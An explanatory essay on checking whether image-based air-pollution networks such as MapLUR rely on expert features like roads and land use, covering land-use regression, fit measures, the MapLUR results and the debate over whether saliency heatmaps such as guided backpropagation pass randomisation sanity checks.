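# Checking Image Models Against Known Features Such as Roads and Land Use

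## Background: pollution maps, expert features and networks that learn from pixels

Some neural networks estimate a property of a place, such as air pollution, residents' income or building damage, directly from a map, aerial photograph or satellite image. No expert tells them what to look for. To understand such a network, researchers often compare its outputs with features that specialists already consider important, such as roads and land use, and take agreement as a sign that the network has learned something sound. *MapLUR* (Steininger, Kobs and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to a network that estimates air pollution from street maps. Air pollution is a good test case because researchers had already listed the features that matter and developed a standard way of using them.

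### Why cities need estimates between stations

Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), a gas that comes from road traffic and other high-temperature combustion, can vary sharply over a few dozen metres. The City of London, London's financial district, monitored it at 83 places in 2025. The City of London Corporation's *Air Quality Annual Status Report for 2025* (2026) gives annual means ranging from 18.2 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) at a building in the Barbican to 45.1 at Walbrook Wharf, which is above the national objective of 40. The Walbrook Wharf sampler is 2.5 metres from the kerb. About 45 metres away, at Bell Wharf Lane, the samplers are 10.5 metres from the kerb and the mean was 28.1, well below the objective.

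Few places have that many instruments. Kumar (2026) estimated in *Delhi's air quality monitoring network* that 51% of Delhi's population would live more than 2 km from a station even after the city added 13 to its existing 46. OpenAQ, a non-profit that collects measurements worldwide, reported in its survey *Open Air Quality Data* (2026) that a third of countries do not monitor air pollution at all.

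Governments therefore rely on estimates, sometimes heavily. The UK government's *Non-technical annex on UK supplementary modelling assessment* (2026) explains that the country's yearly assessment compares both measured and modelled concentrations with the legal limits. Ricardo's *Technical report on UK supplementary modelling assessment* (2025) lists nine zones above the annual NO₂ limit in 2023, one identified by measurement and eight by supplementary modelling. The UK uses dispersion models, which calculate how a pollutant spreads using estimated emissions and weather data. These models need a detailed inventory of emissions by source, so health researchers who want a figure for each home address often choose a less demanding statistical method.

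### Land-use regression

Land-use regression predicts pollution at unmeasured places from descriptions of their surroundings. *A review of geospatial exposure models and approaches for health data integration* (Clark, Zilber and colleagues, 2024) credits Briggs and colleagues with developing it for air pollution. The modeller collects readings from monitoring sites and describes each site's surroundings in numbers. Usually, the modeller draws a circle around the site, called a buffer, and adds up what lies inside it, such as metres of main road, hectares of industry and number of residents. Other numbers are distances, for instance to the nearest traffic signal. A regression then relates these numbers to the readings. The modeller can compute the same numbers from a map for any other point and use the fitted equation to estimate pollution there.

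A domain feature is a measurable property, such as the length of main road within 50 metres, that experts already link to the quantity of interest. It is also a hand-crafted feature if a person defines and computes it before any model processes the data. Crafting features can take a lot of work. In *National Empirical Models of Air Pollution Using Microscale Measures*, Lu, Marshall and colleagues (2021) started from about 360 geographic variables for the United States, with circular buffers from 50 metres to 30 km, because nobody knew in advance which buffer size suited which variable.

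A small example shows what comes out. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose the fit, which picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, gives

NO₂ = 22 + 0.10 × R + 0.20 × A − 0.01 × D

where R is the length of main road within 50 metres (in metres), A the area of industrial land within 500 metres (in hectares) and D the distance to the nearest traffic signal (in metres). A point with 100 metres of main road in its circle, 5 hectares of industry and a signal 40 metres off gets 22 + 10 + 1 − 0.4 = 32.6 µg/m³. A back street with the same industry, no main road and a signal 300 metres off gets 22 + 0 + 1 − 3 = 20.

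An expert can check every coefficient in this equation against the physics. Traffic emits NO₂, so more main road should raise the estimate, and it does. Cars stop and pull away at signals, which raises emissions, so the estimate should fall with distance from a signal. The expert can also check the coefficients' sizes. If the road coefficient were 1.0 instead of 0.10, 100 metres of main road would add 100 µg/m³, more than twice the highest annual mean in the City of London, and the modeller would look for a mistake.

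Real equations look much the same. *High resolution annual average air pollution concentration maps for the Netherlands* (Schmitz, Beelen and colleagues, 2019) maps the country in cells of 5 by 5 metres, using equations that an earlier European project had fitted to readings from 80 sites for NO₂ and 40 for particles. The equation for PM₁₀, airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across, starts at 23.71 µg/m³ and adds 0.015 for each metre of major road within 50 metres, so 100 metres of major road adds 1.5 µg/m³. It also has terms for traffic within 500 metres and population within 5 km. Every slope in the six Dutch equations is positive. The slopes for distance are positive because the modellers used the inverse of distance, which grows as the road gets nearer.

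That result is less of a discovery than it seems. Most land-use regressions follow a selection procedure from the same European project, which, according to Clark and colleagues, allows a variable that stands for a source of pollution to have only a positive coefficient. *Development of land use regression models for nitrogen dioxide, ultrafine particles*, a study of Swiss regions, included a variable only if its effect ran in the direction fixed beforehand and it did not flip the direction of a variable already in the model. Researchers sometimes leave a sign open. In *Spatio-Temporal Variation-Induced Group Disparity of Intra-Urban NO2 Exposure*, wind speed was expected to lower NO₂, but no direction was set for humidity because earlier studies disagreed about it. Where a direction is set, a variable that breaks the rule is dropped however well it predicts, so a finished land-use regression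 can hardly contradict its makers about whether roads raise or lower pollution. A network trained on raw images has no such rule, so researchers have to test whether it agrees with the experts.

A plausible coefficient does not prove that a feature causes pollution. It gives the change in the estimate for one more unit of that feature while the other features in the equation stay constant, but features left out of the equation can still vary. For example, main roads also have bus stops and restaurants. If no variable counts these, the road coefficient includes their contribution to pollution.

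The hand-crafted list also leaves things out. Schmitz and colleagues warn that pollution at individual addresses may differ from their map because of a narrow street canyon, stop-and-go traffic near a signal or an unusual number of old diesel cars. Pictures can supply some of the missing detail. In *Advancing Air Pollution Exposure Models with Open-Vocabulary Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues (2025) ran street-level photographs of Amsterdam through networks that recognise objects and fed the results into a land-use regression. Chimneys, traffic lights and shops were useful predictors, though for NO₂ they raised R², a measure of fit, by at most 0.05. The features in that model still have names because experts chose which objects to search for.

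### Two measures of fit

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. Written out,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

If three sites have true values of 20, 30 and 40 µg/m³ and a model predicts 22, 29 and 37, the errors are 2, 1 and 3 in size, and their squares add up to 14. The true values differ from their mean of 30 by 10, 0 and 10, and the squares of these differences add up to 200. So R² is 1 − 14/200 = 0.93. A model that always predicted 30 would score 0, and one with a larger sum of squared errors than that would score below 0.

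Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √(14/3), or about 2.2 µg/m³. It has the same units as the predicted quantity and gives extra weight to large errors.

R² and RMSE can rank the same maps differently. When Schmitz and colleagues compared their maps with measurements from Dutch national monitoring stations, NO₂ had the higher R² (0.85, against 0.57 for PM₁₀) but also the larger RMSE (6.7 µg/m³, against 2.0). R² measures errors relative to the spread of the true values, so a pollutant that varies a lot from place to place can have both a high R² and large errors.

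R² values from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, use the name for the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, which ignores a constant error. If the predictions for the three sites had been 10, 20 and 30, each 10 too low, the squared correlation would be a perfect 1, but R² by the formula above would be 1 − 300/200 = −0.5.

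### What a convolutional network does with an image

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network passes small grids of weights, called filters, over these numbers. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have three rows that each read −1, 0, 1. On a black-and-white image where black is 0 and white is 1, the products add up to 0 over a uniform patch and to 3 over a patch where only the right-hand column is white. This filter therefore detects changes from dark to light, going from left to right, such as the left edge of a pale road on dark ground.

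Each filter's outputs form a new grid, and a layer contains many filters. The network typically sets negative outputs to zero, shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and passes them to another layer, whose filters combine the patterns from the previous one. After several rounds, each number depends on a large part of the original picture. The last layers merge these numbers into the output, which for a pollution model is a single concentration.

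Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The network produces an estimate for an image with a known answer, and an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. This process repeats many times over the whole set of examples. Because training optimises only for accuracy, a filter need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. One filter may respond to both road edges and building outlines, while what a planner calls a main road may be represented across dozens of filters. Learned features therefore come without names, and researchers have to test by experiment whether a name fits.

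Anyone who has the file for such a model can read every weight, so calling it a black box is slightly misleading, but the weights are hard to interpret. The invented regression above has four numbers, each with a unit and a meaning. A single layer that turns sixteen grids into sixteen new ones with three-by-three filters has 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 weights, and none of them means anything on its own.

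A neural network can still use expert features. *High-resolution Nitrogen Dioxide Maps Reveal Exposure Limit Breaches across Europe* (2026) uses a network to estimate hourly NO₂ at a resolution of 10 metres, with inputs that include roads, buildings, terrain, population and weather data. A purely data-driven image model receives only raw pixels, so it has to learn any substitute for road length from them.

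### What a reader may want from an interpretation

Someone who asks for an interpretable model may want any of several things, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all of them. For example, a network might take as input street maps that show main roads in red.

One goal is to learn what the model responds to, which is a fact about the network alone. If a researcher repaints a red line grey and the estimate drops, the network responds to red lines, at least on that map.

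Red lines on a map predict NO₂ because the mapmaker colours main roads red, main roads carry much of the traffic, and engines emit the gas. This kind of explanation requires domain knowledge, because inspecting the network cannot supply it. For this kind of explanation, a match with a known feature is reassuring.

The third is a warning of when the model will fail, which a person can lack even with the other two answers. Monitoring around Bank, a junction in the City of London where traffic has fallen, shows how this can happen. At the Magistrates Court there, annual mean NO₂ fell from 56 µg/m³ in 2019 to 25.7 in 2025. On nearby Cannon Street it went from 40 to 42, although the 2025 figure is based on less than five months of readings. The City of London Corporation attributes the difference to traffic, which did not fall as much on Cannon Street, an arterial route away from the junction.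 A model that had learned in 2019 to rely on road length would have had a good feature and a correct physical explanation. It would still have missed most of the difference between these two sites in 2025, because road length barely changes when vehicles leave a street.

Steininger and colleagues mention a related worry that purely data-driven models may rely on unreliable features, which work in one dataset but not in others. Such a feature is usually called a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the dataset without being the signal the model was meant to learn, and it fails on data where it no longer accompanies that signal. Similarly, a pupil who notices that the longest option in a multiple-choice quiz is usually correct will score well until a teacher makes all the options the same length.

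## A network that estimates air pollution from street maps, and the argument made from it

In land-use regression, modellers usually craft features from whatever data a city holds. Some of that data is not public, so other researchers struggle to reproduce the model or apply it to another city. To address this, Steininger and colleagues proposed the DOG (data-driven, open, global) paradigm, under which a model should find its own features in data that anyone can obtain for any part of the world. They demonstrated it with MapLUR, which takes an image of a street map and estimates the annual mean NO₂ at its centre.

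### Data and design

Such a network needs thousands of places with a known concentration, far more than a city's monitoring stations can supply. Steininger and colleagues used simulated annual means from the London Atmospheric Emissions Inventory. They trained the network on 3,000 points in Central London and tested it on 1,500 others.

Each point came with a map tile 80 metres square, so the nearest edge is only 40 metres from the point. The tile shows the street outside and the block behind it, but not an industrial estate 300 metres away or how many people live within 5 km. A land-use regression can include both.

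The network has 15 blocks in a row, each with a convolutional layer and a step that rescales the values in the layer's output grids to a common range. Six of the blocks also shrink these grids. If each of the six halves the width and height, the final grids are 1/64 as wide and as tall as the original image. Nothing in the design is specific to roads or land use.

In *Deep Learning for Geospatial Environmental Regression*, Steininger (2022) describes how the team chose the network's settings. They split the 3,000 training points into ten parts, trained on nine and checked the result on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for checking. They did not use the 1,500 test points to choose the settings. The team then trained and tested each model 40 times and averaged the scores.

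### Accuracy and the number of points it takes

The three models compared with MapLUR all used hand-crafted features and followed designs from earlier pollution research. One was a linear regression, and another was a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that takes a list of numbers instead of an image. The third was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts places by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is more than 60 metres of main road nearby.

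| Model | Input | R² | RMSE (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the mean | none | 0.000 | 13.971 |
| Linear regression | hand-crafted features | 0.487 | 10.004 |
| Multilayer perceptron | hand-crafted features | 0.499 | 9.887 |
| Random forest | hand-crafted features | 0.662 | 8.119 |
| MapLUR | OpenStreetMap | 0.673 | 8.002 |
| MapLUR | Google Maps | 0.537 | 8.918 |
| MapLUR | satellite images | 0.206 | 12.389 |
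| MapLUR | OpenStreetMap and satellite images | 0.660 | 8.112 |

The version trained on OpenStreetMap narrowly came first, with an RMSE about 0.12 µg/m³ lower than the random forest's. Steininger and colleagues found the difference statistically significant across the 40 runs. Those runs differ in how training started but use the same test points, so the result rules out a lucky start. It provides little evidence about whether the lead would hold with a different draw of 1,500 points.

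Most of the improvement over linear regression doesn't come from learning from pixels. The random forest, which also uses hand-crafted features, raises R² by 0.175 over the linear model, and the network, MapLUR, adds another 0.011. MapLUR is mainly more convenient, since it is about as accurate as the random forest without anyone having to craft the features.

The RMSE and R² in the Google Maps row don't seem to match. Going by the RMSE of the model that always predicts the mean, an RMSE of 8.918 corresponds to an R² of about 0.59, not 0.537. There may be a misprint, or a few of the 40 runs may have gone badly wrong. R² depends on squared error, so such runs would lower the average R² by more than the average RMSE would suggest. The Google Maps version does worse than the OpenStreetMap version on both measures anyway.

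MapLUR needed about 900 training points to match the random forest. That is more than ten times the 83 places where the City of London monitors NO₂, or the 80 sites behind the Dutch NO₂ equation. Steininger recommends MapLUR for datasets with thousands of measured places, random forests or perceptrons for hundreds, and linear regression for a few dozen. By that rule, most cities should stay with linear regression, because they typically have well under 100 measured sites. This partly conflicts with the hope of a global method, since the map images are available almost everywhere but the pollution readings are not.

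### What the map's colours already contain

The network scored 0.673 when trained on street maps and 0.206 when trained on another kind of picture of the same 3,000 places. The most likely reason is that people have already identified features such as roads in a street map.

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. They record what each object is, and a stylesheet, a set of drawing rules written by people, turns those records into coloured pixels. The map ranks roads by importance, from motorways through trunk, primary and secondary roads down to residential streets, and has drawing rules for each class. Its key lists residential, commercial and industrial land separately, along with parks, forest and water. These are much the same features that a modeller would use in a land-use regression.

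An invented example shows how easily a network can turn such colours into an expert feature. In it, each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and the map shows main roads in pink (1.0, 0.6, 0.6), side streets in white (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) and everything else in light grey (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A one-pixel filter with weights of 1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue gives 0.4 on a main road and 0 elsewhere. The tile is 100 by 100 pixels, each 0.8 metres wide, and a main road 10 pixels wide runs straight across it. The road covers 1,000 pixels, so the filter's outputs add up to 400. Dividing by 5 gives 80, the length in metres of main road in the tile, which is the most familiar feature in land-use regression.

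In a satellite image, main roads and side streets are both grey, so the network has to tell them apart by width, lane markings or traffic. Steininger suspects that noise also made the satellite version less accurate, since the cars and pedestrians in a single image may not be typical of the street. Adding satellite images to the street map lowered R² slightly, from 0.673 to 0.660.

The Google Maps result fits this explanation. Steininger and colleagues count at least four road colours in OpenStreetMap and two in Google Maps, so Google Maps gives the network less information about road class. The two maps also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of road colours. A better test would be to redraw the OpenStreetMap tiles with every road in the same colour, retrain the network and measure how far R² falls.

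More evidence comes from OpenLUR, a sister project that Steininger also describes. Its software computes named features, such as the length of large streets nearby and the distance to the nearest traffic signal, directly from OpenStreetMap records. The team tested these features on ultrafine particles at 200 places in Zurich, where other researchers had already built features by hand, partly from data that is not public. In three of the four seasons, the automatic features gave better predictions than the handmade ones, raising R² by 0.03 to 0.19 depending on the season and the model. In the remaining season, they did worse with three of the four models. These results suggest that the volunteers' map categories are useful for predicting pollution even without a network that processes the map image.

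A network can estimate air pollution without a map. Weichenthal, Dons and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Citizen Science and Deep Learning for Large-Scale Estimation*, trained networks on aerial photographs of Flanders, using about 20,000 NO₂ measurements that households, schools and companies had collected with cheap samplers. The photographs alone gave an R² of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for land-use regression and 0.58 for a dispersion model on the same measurements. As in London, the network slightly outperformed the best model built on expert features.

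Several differences could explain why photographs worked in Flanders and failed in London. Each Flemish network was trained on about 16,000 places, more than five times as many as MapLUR. Its input was two photographs of each place, one about 120 metres across and the other about 970. Its training also started from the weights of a network that had already learned to estimate particle pollution from satellite images. MapLUR's 0.206 therefore comes from one network with 3,000 examples and a narrow view, and doesn't set a general limit on what photographs can do.

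### How far "purely data-driven" applies

MapLUR counts as a purely data-driven image model because it was not given rules about which pink lines matter or how to add them up. But the map images it uses already contain people's decisions about which roads are important and which land is industrial. Land-use regression also uses human classifications, but takes them from a table of numbers. The Flemish network is data-driven in a stronger sense because it uses camera images, in which roads have not been sorted into classes.

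The map's categories also limit what the network can learn. In OpenStreetMap's key, industrial land shares an entry with railway land, waterworks and wastewater plants, so the fill colour does not distinguish a factory yard from a railway yard. The plain background appears only where the map has nothing more specific to show, possibly because volunteers have not yet described the land. The map's colours can also change. OpenStreetMap restyled its roads in 2015 and its water in 2017, so a network trained on the old colours would have received different pixels for an identical street after the change.

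Some modellers now give their networks the map categories explicitly. *High-resolution Nitrogen Dioxide Maps Reveal Exposure Limit Breaches across Europe*, the 2026 work mentioned earlier, takes roads, buildings and land use from OpenStreetMap and gives its network a separate layer of ones and zeros for each category, with roads split by class. It also supplies estimated daily traffic added up within circles of 50 metres to 5 km, a feature taken from land-use regression, and unnamed numerical features that another network derived from satellite data. The model's R² was 0.571 at monitoring stations left out of training, but it was predicting hourly values across a continent, a different task from MapLUR's estimation of annual means in one city.

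It is not very surprising that MapLUR responds to roads and land use. An 80-metre street map tile also shows buildings, place names and symbols, but roads and coloured areas fill most of it, and the map's designers chose the colours to make the categories easy to distinguish. A network that predicts NO₂ well from such a tile almost has to use roads and land use in some way. The same finding would be more informative for a network trained on photographs, which also contain shadows, cars, roof materials and traces of the season.

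### The worry about unreliable features

A good test score does not show that a network will work outside the area and dataset it was trained on. MapLUR's test points lie in the same part of London as its training points, and their NO₂ values come from the same inventory. If the network had learned a quirk of that dataset, the quirk would help it on the test points too.

Steininger and colleagues had this danger in mind when they wrote of "unreliable features". They answer that MapLUR's outputs follow features that land-use regression already uses. Their evidence comes from heatmaps of the network's responses and from artificial map tiles they drew for the purpose. They write that the features the network learns are easy to interpret and closely resemble the traditional ones.

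Weichenthal and colleagues reason similarly about their aerial photographs. They describe the network as a modified land-use regression that learns combinations of land-use features by itself. Their heatmaps highlighted green areas at a site with low pollution and streets at a site with high pollution, and they call this "reassuring" because it fits what is known about NO₂ sources.

### The argument in five premises

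The argument from "the outputs follow roads and land use" to "the network can be trusted in another city" takes several steps. The list below is a reconstruction, and Steininger and colleagues do not set out their argument in this form.

1. The checks show that the network's outputs vary with roads and land use.
2. The checks correctly report what the network uses.
3. Known features account for most of the network's output.
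4. A network that uses features experts recognise is using the intended signal.
5. A network that uses the intended signal will also work in other places.

The MapLUR paper states premise 1 explicitly, and its checks are direct evidence for it. Steininger later wrote, more strongly, that MapLUR learns to detect streets and correctly associates them with higher pollution.

That stronger wording already relies on premise 2. An algorithm produces the heatmap by analyzing the network, and it can be wrong about which pixels mattered. Anyone who cites a heatmap as evidence of what the network uses has to assume that the algorithm was right.

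Steininger and colleagues never claim premise 3, that roads and land use explain most of the output, so readers have to supply it. They expect features they did not check, such as the curvature of streets and signs on the map, to matter as well. The omission is easy to miss because a check can succeed even if the premise is false. Suppose the network's estimates for two streets differ by 12 µg/m³, and road class is responsible for 5 of them. Repainting a side street as a main road would raise the estimate, as an expert would predict. The other 7 µg/m³ would still come from features nobody had checked, and some of those could be unreliable.

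Premise 4 is implicit in the reply. The reply addresses a worry about unreliable features by pointing to familiar ones, which works only if familiar features are reliable. The readings around Bank show that they can be unreliable, because traffic fell there while the roads stayed in place.

In support of premise 5, the authors offer the hope that their paradigm will lead to "globally generalizable" models, but they tested MapLUR only in London. Weichenthal and colleagues share the ambition of a single global model but are more cautious about how to build one. They expect to need more NO₂ measurements, particularly for places that look different from Flanders or have a different spread of pollution.

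A researcher who just wants to know whether MapLUR responds to roads needs only premises 1 and 2. To rule out a shortcut, the researcher also needs premises 3 and 4. Researchers who want to use the London network for a health study in Manchester or Lagos, without local readings to check it against, need all five.

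## Heatmaps: whether they show that a model uses roads and land use

The heatmaps that Steininger and colleagues made for MapLUR are attribution maps, which score each pixel by its supposed influence on the network's output. Bright roads in these maps support premise 1, that the output varies with roads and land use, only if premise 2 is also true, that the scores reflect what the network does. There is good reason to doubt premise 2 here, because in several experiments the method behind MapLUR's heatmaps produced almost the same picture for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

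### From gradients to heatmaps

Most attribution methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel value changes. For an image x and an output S, the gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient consists of the coefficients w₁ and w₂, so it gives the same information as the regression equation. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image. An algorithm computes it one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. The algorithm sets the gradient to zero wherever the network set a negative value to zero, because a tiny change in the pixels would have left that value at zero.

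A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a tile has so much red road that the NO₂ estimate has levelled off. One more red pixel would barely change the estimate, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though removing the whole road would lower the estimate a lot. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank one to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the blank and real images.

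Steininger and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which adds one rule to the plain gradient. Let f be a unit's output and R the gradient that reaches the unit from the layer above. The unit then passes down:

- plain gradient: R if f > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The extra condition makes the heatmap cleaner, but it also hides features that lower the output. For example, suppose a network has one unit that detects roads and one that detects parks, and its estimate is 30 + 10 × road − 5 × park. On a tile where both units output 1, the estimate is 35 µg/m³. The gradient is 10 for the road unit and −5 for the park unit. Guided backpropagation keeps the 10 and replaces the −5 with 0, so the park looks irrelevant in the heatmap, although removing it would raise the estimate to 40.

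Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, which outputs several small grids A¹, A² and so on. It averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions in grid k

map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

For example, one grid might have a weight of 0.5 and a 4 in its top-left cell, and another might have a weight of −0.2 and a 3 in its bottom-right cell, with zeros everywhere else. The map's top-left value is then 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bottom-right total is −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which becomes 0 on the map because it is negative.

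Software then stretches this small map over the whole image, so the resulting heatmap is blurry. MapLUR's input is 224 pixels wide and is halved six times, which leaves a final grid of three by three cells, each covering about 27 metres of London. At that resolution, Grad-CAM could hardly separate a road from the houses beside it. For finer detail, researchers often multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

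### What MapLUR's heatmaps showed

In Steininger and colleagues' example heatmaps, motorways, trunk roads and primary roads are brightest. OpenStreetMap draws these roads in red and orange. Buildings, footpaths and cycle paths are somewhat bright, while water and parks are dark. Pixels near the middle of the tile tend to be brighter than those near its edge.

An air pollution expert would find this pattern sensible. Main roads carry a lot of traffic, and the network estimates NO₂ for a 20-metre square in the middle of the tile. Steininger and colleagues conclude that MapLUR has learned relevant features by itself and seems to ignore water and parks.

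The method doesn't fully support the conclusion about water and parks. Guided backpropagation hides features that lower the estimate, so a dark park could mean either that the network ignores parks or that it has learned to associate them with cleaner air. The difference matters when comparing the network with a land-use regression.

The bright centre also has more than one possible cause. Training may have led the network to give nearby roads the most weight, but convolution also gives pixels at the border less influence. A three-by-three filter centred on each pixel in turn covers an interior pixel nine times, an edge pixel six times and a corner pixel four times. MapLUR has 15 such layers, and each can spread the effect further inwards. An untrained network might therefore give the centre more weight too.

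A few example heatmaps cannot show whether a model uses roads and land use. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heatmaps for networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, notes that applied papers typically show a few heatmaps as illustrations. Readers then cannot tell an informative heatmap from a spatial prior, a pattern that appears in the same part of the frame whatever the image contains.

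### Heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple check for attribution methods. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. The paper tested this in two ways.

The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the heatmaps from before and after. One version randomises the layers in a cascade, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until no trained weights are left. Another randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others intact. The networks tested included Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs and was randomised in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

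They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation checks whether two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, with or without the signs of the scores. Two other measures compare visual structure, such as the direction of edges. Unrelated heatmaps score close to zero on all of these.

| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The heatmap changed |
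| Grad-CAM | The heatmap changed, though one measure of visual structure stayed high |
| Integrated gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained |
| Guided backpropagation | The heatmap stayed almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The heatmap stayed almost the same |

Adebayo and colleagues count the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing and the two guided methods as failing. Their result for integrated gradients shows that judging a heatmap by eye can mislead. For one photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable in the heatmap after they had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the signed rank correlation with the original heatmap had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

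One of their examples is especially close to MapLUR because the network also estimates a quantity from an image. They trained Inception v4 to estimate children's ages in months from bone X-rays. They computed guided-backpropagation heatmaps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights, and the two were "virtually indistinguishable". A doctor shown the heatmap from the random copy could easily have thought that the network was using the right bones.

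The data-randomisation test trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so there is no real relationship between image and label to learn. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network this way until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation heatmap changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant and looked plausible on casual inspection.

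### Why an untrained network finds edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked very similar to the guided-backpropagation heatmaps.

They explain the resemblance with a single-layer network that slides one three-by-three filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient for a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a uniform area, either all nine positions give a positive result or none do. Near an edge, only some do, so the gradient differs from that of the surroundings.

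The filter described earlier, with three rows of −1, 0, 1, is an example. Suppose the left half of an image is black (0), the right half is white (1), and the gradient passes only where the filter's result is above zero. The filter gives 3 at the two columns that touch the boundary and 0 everywhere else. The gradient for the image is then −3 in the last two black columns, +3 in the first two white columns and 0 elsewhere. The heatmap shows a neat line along the boundary, even though the filter has not been trained.

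MapLUR has 15 convolutional layers, so this calculation only suggests what might happen in it. For deeper networks, *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation on a network with random weights recovers the input image. If the input is a street map, an untrained network's heatmap should therefore look something like a street map.

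### The control missing from the London study

A main road on an OpenStreetMap tile is a wide band of strong colour with sharp edges, so it would probably be highlighted in heatmaps from an untrained MapLUR too. Buildings and paths also have edges, because buildings are outlined and paths are drawn as thin lines. Parks and water are mostly flat colour, so an edge detector would find little inside them. Nearly everything that Steininger and colleagues saw in the heatmaps could therefore come from how the map is drawn.

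This is an inference from other networks, and training may well have affected the heatmaps. But Steininger and colleagues report no heatmaps from an untrained network, although the test had been public since 2018, so readers cannot tell by how much. Without that comparison, the heatmaps are weak evidence for premise 1 as well as premise 2, because a heatmap that would look the same for any network cannot show that this network's output varies with roads.

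The control would have taken almost no extra computation. Steininger and colleagues trained MapLUR 40 times, at about 50 minutes a run. Each run began with random weights, so they could have computed the same heatmaps before the first training step.

The result could have been mixed. Suppose that pixels on main roads scored on average six times as high as pixels on side streets in the trained network, and four times as high in the untrained one. Most of the contrast would come from the drawing, but some would come from training. If pixels on both kinds of road scored equally in the untrained network, the original interpretation would be much more plausible.

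Comparing features within one tile would also help. An edge detector would mark riverbanks and park boundaries as readily as the sides of a road. If the trained network's heatmap highlighted a main road but not a riverbank with similar contrast, edges alone could not explain the difference.

Shuffling the labels would take more work but would address the question more directly. The researchers would randomly reassign the 3,000 NO₂ values among the tiles, so that main roads had no relation to NO₂, and train a new network to memorise them. If main roads were still bright in the new network's heatmaps, their brightness in the original heatmaps would be little evidence that MapLUR had learned the link between roads and pollution.

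### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation's failure on sanity checks may have more to do with the test images than with the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and an untrained one will too. The two heatmaps will then agree even if the method is working properly. Photographs with one large object in the centre have a similar problem.

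In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore want to compare trained and untrained networks over several tasks that could use the same image. If H(x; M) is the heatmap of image x for network M, they calculate

Λ(x) = Σₜ [H(x; Mₜ) − H(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network and Pr(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that includes only natural tasks. To reject a method, a researcher would have to find differences close to zero on artificial tasks too.

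Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In a third, they put two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one determined the label.

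In all three, guided backpropagation gave visibly different heatmaps for trained and untrained networks. On the paired photographs, the trained network's heatmap highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's covered both pictures. The evidence is limited to example heatmaps, but they are clear and show that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned.

This helps MapLUR to some extent, because a map tile contains roads, buildings and parks, which makes it more like the paired photographs than like a single digit. MapLUR's heatmaps might therefore be informative. But Yona and Greenfeld could tell that their heatmaps were informative because they had an untrained network for comparison and had built the tasks themselves. Their objection makes the missing control more important, since whether heatmaps are informative seems to depend on the task.

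Itazuri and colleagues disagree more directly with the 2018 finding. They compared heatmaps from three versions of two widely used image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. One version had random weights, one had ordinary training, and one had training that makes a network harder to fool. The guided-backpropagation heatmaps looked very different across the versions, and the team concluded that the method does depend on the weights.

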